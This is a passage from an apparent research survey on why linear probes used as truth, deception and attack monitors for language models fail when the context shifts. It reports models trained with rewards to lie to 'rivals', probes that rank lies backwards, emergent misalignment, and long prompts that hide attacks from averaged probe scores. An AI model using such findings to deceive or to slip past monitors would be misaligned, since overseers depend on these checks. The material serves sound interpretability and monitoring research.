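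| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The 0% means that Gemma gave the non-factual answer to every chakra question. In these conversations the probe's margin and the model's accuracy moved in the same direction, as they would if both depended on the answer the model was about to give. The refitted probe is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the researchers fitted it to keep giving the factual answer on opposite day, when the model almost never did.

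In a further experiment, the researchers added one more exchange to the chakra conversation. The user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on the chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. The margin on the generic questions unexpectedly got worse, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the weaker probe reading didn't mean that the model had become less accurate.

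Lampinen and colleagues count "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", and the consciousness result depends on this label, which some people would dispute. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

### Arguments, stories and smaller models

If a lasting change in what the model treats as true caused the reversal, the reversal should not come and go within a few messages. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming they are conscious and the other denying it. The margin on consciousness questions rose and fell with the side Gemma was speaking for.

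Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after a science-fiction story, supposedly written by the model, about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that was also called Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that representations adapt more when the model has apparently taken a position than when the text is plainly fiction. The comparison uses two stories, which differ from the conversations in content as well as in framing.

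Gemma 3 12B showed the same reversals in a weaker form, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change. Larger models may adapt more, or the smallest one may process long contexts less well. The longer tests omitted Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no prior conversation.

An unsupervised method did not solve the problem. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 CCS probes that classified held-out generic questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a conversation, these probes were usually at or below chance on topic questions. They also often fell below chance on the generic questions, on which the supervised probe had remained accurate.

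### Steering that reverses

Steering can fail for the same reason as probing, because an intervention designed in one context may have a different effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction, this time at the token just before the model answers, to predict whether the answer to a generic question should be "Yes" or "No". Steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes" to the chakra questions in an empty context, but more likely to say "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

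The reversal occurred in one of the two conversations, and it involved a different direction from the one the factuality probe reads, at a different token. It shows that a steering direction can reverse its effect, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the direction the factuality probe found. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring factuality after the answer makes its causal role hard to establish. They add that asking a question might itself change the role the model plays, that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, and that they haven't identified the mechanism behind the changes.

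### Role-play, changed belief or a probe that reads something else

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model's representations reorganise to fit the role it is playing. The two-sided argument is the best evidence for this. The partial recovery after a single critical exchange also fits, and so does the finding that results were similar whether or not Gemma wrote the conversation.

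But another study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), found that role-play alone barely changes truth probes' scores. Llama-3.3-70B played historical figures such as Darwin, and a probe scored statements that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The average false statement scores 0 on the scale used, and the average true one scores 1. Prompting made the model identify itself as the character every time but changed the scores little. Fine-tuning it to speak as the character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05.

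They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This fine-tuning raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. They also asked each model to assert a false claim and then challenged it. The misaligned model stood by its claims 56% of the time, while the model fine-tuned as a character stood by that character's beliefs 14% of the time.

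These results suggest that if a model's belief has changed, it should defend the claim and reason from it, and the probe's reading should change too. Lampinen and colleagues didn't run such tests. The quick reversals during the argument are evidence against a lasting change, but the chakra conversation could still have altered how the model would reason about chakras while that text remained in its context.

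It isn't clear why playing a character moved the probe so much more in one study than in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers, but moving the statements to the model's side of the conversation made no significant difference. An instruction to play Darwin may work more like a story, since it makes the pretence explicit. The studies also used different models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe fitted on plain text to the prompted characters. That probe transferred to chat-formatted statements only in the deeper layers, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 and chance performance at layers 24 to 30. They therefore report the deeper layer, but a character prompt could change the encoding further.

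The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured truth alone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness track the total probability the model gives an answer across all the ways of expressing it. They trained two kinds of probe on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, always labelling the correct answer positive. The first kind was trained on pairs where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability, and the second on pairs where it gave the incorrect answer a higher probability. When tested on the same new questions, the first kind chose correct answers more often than a baseline that uses the answers' average log-probability, and the second kind did worse than the baseline, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by probability still picked out correct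 answers, and beat the baseline on two of the three datasets.

This shows that truth probes can easily learn to use probability as a cue. It doesn't prove that ordinary truth probes do so, because training a probe only on questions that mislead the model is artificial. Tracking probability would explain much of what happened to Gemma, because the chakra conversation made the non-factual answers more probable and left the probability of most generic answers largely unchanged. Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal in steering. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer the model already preferred.

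Probability can't be the whole explanation, since the probe refitted for opposite day had to give the factual answer even when the model found it improbable. But fitting a probe on one misleading context doesn't make it reliable in others. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest or when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Training on all of these cases together gave a direction that worked on all of them. Gemma's probe had learned to ignore opposite day, but the chakra conversation changed the setting in a way its training data had not covered. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that when two candidate properties agree on all the fitting data, probes with perfect accuracy can still disagree completely elsewhere.

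At the end of the chakra conversation, the probe still ranked the answers to most generic science questions correctly, so the context can't have reversed the encoding of factuality as a whole. Either the property the probe tracks changed its value for the chakra answers, or the conversation changed the encoding only for that topic. A new probe fitted on the chakra questions at the end of the conversation would have shown whether the factual answers were still decodable, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't fit one.

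## Telling lost information from a changed encoding

When a probe stops working in a new context, the information may no longer be in the activations, the activations may encode it differently, or the probe may never have read the intended property. If a newly fitted probe succeeds on labelled examples from the new context, the information is still there, but this doesn't show whether the old probe failed because the encoding changed or because it had been reading something else.

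### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied probes that read the wrong property, using a game in which the right answer is always known. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt defines which letter stands for which value. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial, so always giving the same letter doesn't work.

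Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial: the secret bit, the answer the game prescribes, whether the prescribed letter comes earlier or later in the alphabet, and the answer the model actually gave. The table shows how the first three labels relate in prompts where K means 1 and L means 0.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
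| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, where the model should be honest, using the secret bits as labels. A researcher who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same labels and get the same probe. The two candidate labels are aliased, meaning they agree on all the fitting data, so the data can't show which one the probe tracks. Held-out ally trials don't help, because the two labels agree there too. The letter is not aliased with the bit, since K means 0 in some of the other trials.

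On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $x_1$ a random rival trial with bit 1 and $x_0$ a random rival trial with bit 0. Leaving out ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}=P\big(s(x_1)>s(x_0)\big),\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=P\big(s(x_0)>s(x_1)\big)=1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

The two AUROCs therefore sum to one regardless of the model's behavior. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer.

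### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards. The model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial tested and almost never lied to allies.

A probe fitted on ally trials, reading the final layer just before the model answers, had an AUROC of 0.006 on about 150 held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The secret bit was still linearly decodable, because a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the bit as the label throughout, reached 1.000 in all three runs. The first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

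An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the bit, and the second is 3 or −3 depending on the coming answer. The activations on ally trials are $(1,3)$ for bit 1 and $(-1,-3)$ for bit 0, so a difference-of-means probe fitted to them has direction $(2,6)$. On rival trials, the activations are $(1,-3)$ for bit 1 and $(-1,3)$ for bit 0, which score −16 and 16, so the probe ranks every pair backwards. If the fitting data include both kinds of trial equally, the means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the probe's direction is $(2,0)$, which depends only on the bit.

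The results at different layers are consistent with this explanation. In Gemma, the probe fitted on ally trials read the bit correctly through layer 16 of 42 and deteriorated from about layer 24. In one run, its AUROC was 0 from layer 29 onwards. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. If later layers represent the coming answer more strongly, a probe fitted there on ally trials will rely more on the answer.

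The probe fitted on both kinds of trial can't be reading the bit from a linear combination of just the prescribed answer and who is asking. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and the opposite answer for rivals, so it varies like the product of those two features, which no linear function of them can reproduce.

Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't force one. Probes fitted on ally trials also reversed in Llama-3.1-8B (0.056) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.023) after reward training had made both models lie reliably to rivals. They did not reverse in a Llama model trained with other settings (0.815) or in a Mistral-7B model (0.969). Both of these models gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so they lied about half the time by coincidence. Their overall lying rates would have made them look like models that had only partly learned to deceive, so Jayabahu recommends calculating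 the rate separately for each value of the bit.

Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, not something the model worked out. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But this model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered only 73.3% of the ally questions correctly. Three attempts to train a model with rewards on this version failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 is established only for a bit that the prompt states.

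The successful probe was also fitted on about 700 examples, while the other had about 350. Extra ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but without a comparison at equal size we can't say how much of the improvement came from separating them. There is also no good evidence that the model uses the recovered direction. Pushing Gemma's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

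### Labels that agree most of the time

Many deception probes use pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. The label is which instruction the prompt contained, although the researchers want to detect lying. Suppose each instruction appears equally often, on questions where the deceptive one asks for a lie. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share

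$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

of the trials. On one pair of instructions in Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, which gives 0.785. Gemma never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, which gives 1, or complete aliasing.

A researcher can calculate $\gamma$ without a probe or activations and use it to estimate how many trials a test needs. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, about 500 trials should give 25 on which the labels disagree. If $\gamma$ is 1, the labels never disagree, so no number of trials is enough.

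Jayabahu tested whether such probes track lying by fitting them on four wordings of the instructions and testing on a fifth. Only two of the five wordings gave enough lies and truthful answers for the comparison. Among rival trials with the deceptive instruction, the final-layer probe's AUROC for distinguishing lies from truthful answers was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other. A monitor built this way could therefore tend to rank lies above truthful answers or below them, depending on the wording.

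### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare conditions by fitting a new probe in each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the system prompt, which varied in how strongly and in what words they told the model to deceive rivals. The model's weights stayed the same, and it answered with the digit itself. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials of one reference version and used it as the frozen probe for the other 14. Jayabahu also refitted a probe on each version's ally trials.

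On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The refitted probes alone might suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of the truth. However, the frozen probe's direction still ranked the bit correctly in every version.

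The refitted probes varied so much because each was fitted on aliased data, in which the bit and the answer can't be told apart. Any direction that separates the ally trials satisfies the fitting procedure, so small changes in the activations can shift the fitted direction from reading mostly the bit to reading mostly the answer. The activations did change with the prompt, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials in all 14 versions.

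Frozen probes can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on both allies and rivals, with the bit stated in the prompt, to the task in which Gemma had to infer the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. In another test, every fitting prompt used the rule "more than", so the bit was 1 whenever the first quantity was larger. When the rule changed to "fewer than", the frozen probe scored exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20, while a refitted probe scored 1.000. The frozen probe had learned which quantity was larger, which determines the bit only when the rule is fixed.

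The same question arises when a model's weights change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt pairs several entities with a task each, then adds distracting text and a question about one entity, and the probe predicts that entity's task. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the start of training, but only to 0.792 for one refitted at each stage.

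Refitting therefore recovered about half of the drop, so that half can't be lost information. The remaining 0.072 may come from information that disappeared or that became harder for a linear probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their comparison doesn't distinguish a rotation of the encoding from a loss of information.

### Could aliasing explain the reversals in conversation?

Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the fitting data for the truth probe that reversed during conversations with Gemma 3 27B. This guarded against the kind of aliasing in Jayabahu's game, but it only separated factuality from the answer the model is supposed to give. Opposite day presupposes that the real answer hasn't changed, so "factual" and "true according to the position the speaker has taken" agree on every fitting example. After the chakra conversation, they still agree on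 basic science but disagree about chakras. A probe for the speaker's position would therefore keep working on the generic questions and reverse on the chakra questions, as this probe did.

This explanation fits the results but remains untested. Probes that Lampinen and colleagues fitted without the opposite-day prompts reversed in much the same way, so adding those prompts evidently did little to remove the cause of the reversal. This gives the explanation some support. A direct test would fit a probe on several conversations in which the speaker's position is factually wrong on some topics, then apply it to a conversation on a new topic. If the probe ranked the answers correctly there, the earlier probe was probably reading the speaker's position. If it reversed again, the encoding of factuality itself may depend on the conversation.

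### Transfer across prompts

Prompt wording strongly affects which direction a probe finds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 linear deception probes and found that system prompt design accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit because a monitor's probes must be chosen in advance.

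Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, isolated the effect of wording on probes for whether a model takes its input to be a test. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and placed the same task text inside each. Each of the 36 pairs gave one difference-of-means direction per model. Directions from the same pair, fitted on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

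Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate how much two probes disagree, but the scores changed too. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Noël found that the correlation between model size and probe score was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël's range includes both. The score measures how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranks every example backwards gets the same score as a perfect one.

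More examples of the same prompt would not have fixed this. Noël estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the score ranks models. The estimate was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

Probes transfer better when the task stays the same. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested a frozen probe on prompts of the same kind as in the Olmo study. In all six models, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence when they changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The advantage averaged 0.10 across these changes. When they made two changes at once, the probe kept its advantage in five of the six models.

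### Transfer across corpora and answer lengths

A new dataset usually changes topic, style and difficulty together. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these changes for probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 questions from the exam collection MedQA, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and informal. Linear probes fitted on the textbook versions, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.775 on held-out textbook questions.

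| Change from the fitting data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties not used in fitting | 0.03 |
| Another writing style | 0.10 |
| MMLU, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Fitting on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and lowered performance on textbook questions by at most 0.03. So part of the loss from changing style came from the narrow fitting data.

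The probes fell close to chance on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA, keeping the answers unchanged, and the AUROC was 0.559 against 0.561 for the originals, which rules out question format as the cause. The combined effects of style and specialty are also too small to explain the drop. By elimination, they suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written. If those answers mislead the model as well as the probe, the activations may contain less information about which answer is correct, and a better-fitted probe would not fully recover the loss.

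Answer length matters as well as source. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They scored each probe by how much the remaining answers improve as the least certain ones are removed, where 1 is the best possible order of removal and 0 is chance. The table shows the scores of a small MLP probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test datasets for each answer length.

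| Fitting data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Other datasets, including some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only when the fitting and test data came from the same dataset. For long answers, it did little better than chance on other datasets. Linear probes fitted and tested within each dataset still worked, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second, because a probe may instead have learned a cue, such as a type of question the model finds hard,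 that predicts correctness only in the dataset it was fitted on.

In long answers, the correctness label depends on the grader. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model to grade the fitting examples and a different automatic grader for the test, the probe scored −0.08 even on the dataset it was fitted on. With the same grader for both, it scored 0.39. A probe can therefore appear to lose the information only because the two graders disagree about which answers are correct.

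### Long prompts and pooled scores

A probe can also fail in a long prompt even if every token's activation encodes the property as before. Kramár and colleagues fitted probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages its token scores. Suppose that 50 tokens of an attack score 4 and all others score −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens containing the same attack, so the probe misses the attack in the longer prompt.

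| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, weighted average over tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average in any ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

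The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but with enough other tokens its average also hides the attack. Changing only the linear probe's pooling, so that it used the highest token score, reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. The probe then wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts, because a very long prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. The ten-token window avoided most of these false alarms.

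Only the probe in the last row was fitted on long prompts, so attacks in long prompts must have remained readable from the activations in much the same way. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Here, a refitted probe would have succeeded, which might have suggested that the encoding had changed when the problem was the averaging.

### A diagnostic procedure

These results suggest how to investigate a probe that fails in a new context.

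1. List the properties that agree with the intended label in the fitting data, such as the expected answer, the output token, the topic or the speaker's position. Measure how often each agrees with the label.
2. Add fitting examples on which these properties disagree with the label. Vary the wording of the prompts before adding more examples of the same prompt.
3. Fit one probe on the original context (frozen), one on the new context (refitted) and one on both (mixed). Use the same number of examples for each and test all three on the same held-out trials. Report AUROC as well as accuracy, and compare the refitted probe with a control for what it could learn from its labels.
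4. If the probe combines scores from several tokens, examine the scores of individual tokens before and after the change of context.
5. Test the mixed probe on contexts it was not fitted on, including longer prompts and new topics.

The table shows what the results in the new context usually mean.

| Frozen | Refitted | Mixed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls, AUROC stays high | Works | Works | The scores have shifted, and a new threshold is enough |
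| Fails | Works | Works | The old probe read an aliased property, or the encoding moved to other directions |
| Fails | Works | Fails | The two contexts encode the property in conflicting ways |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or this kind of probe can't read it |

A mixed probe can succeed even when the two contexts use different encodings. In the earlier four-statement example, true and false statements differ in the first coordinate in one context and in the second in the other. A probe that adds the two coordinates and predicts "true" when the sum is above 1 classifies all eight points correctly. It would fail in a third context that used a different coordinate, so a mixed probe needs testing on contexts outside its fitting data.

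Refitting only on the new context can mislead in a similar way. A probe fitted only on rival trials in Jayabahu's game could succeed by reading the answer the model is about to give and reversing it, which would make it wrong about allies, so the fitting data need both kinds of trial. But a developer who has never caught a model lying has no labelled lies to fit on. If a truth probe fitted only on honest answers later scores below chance, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model has stopped representing the truth.
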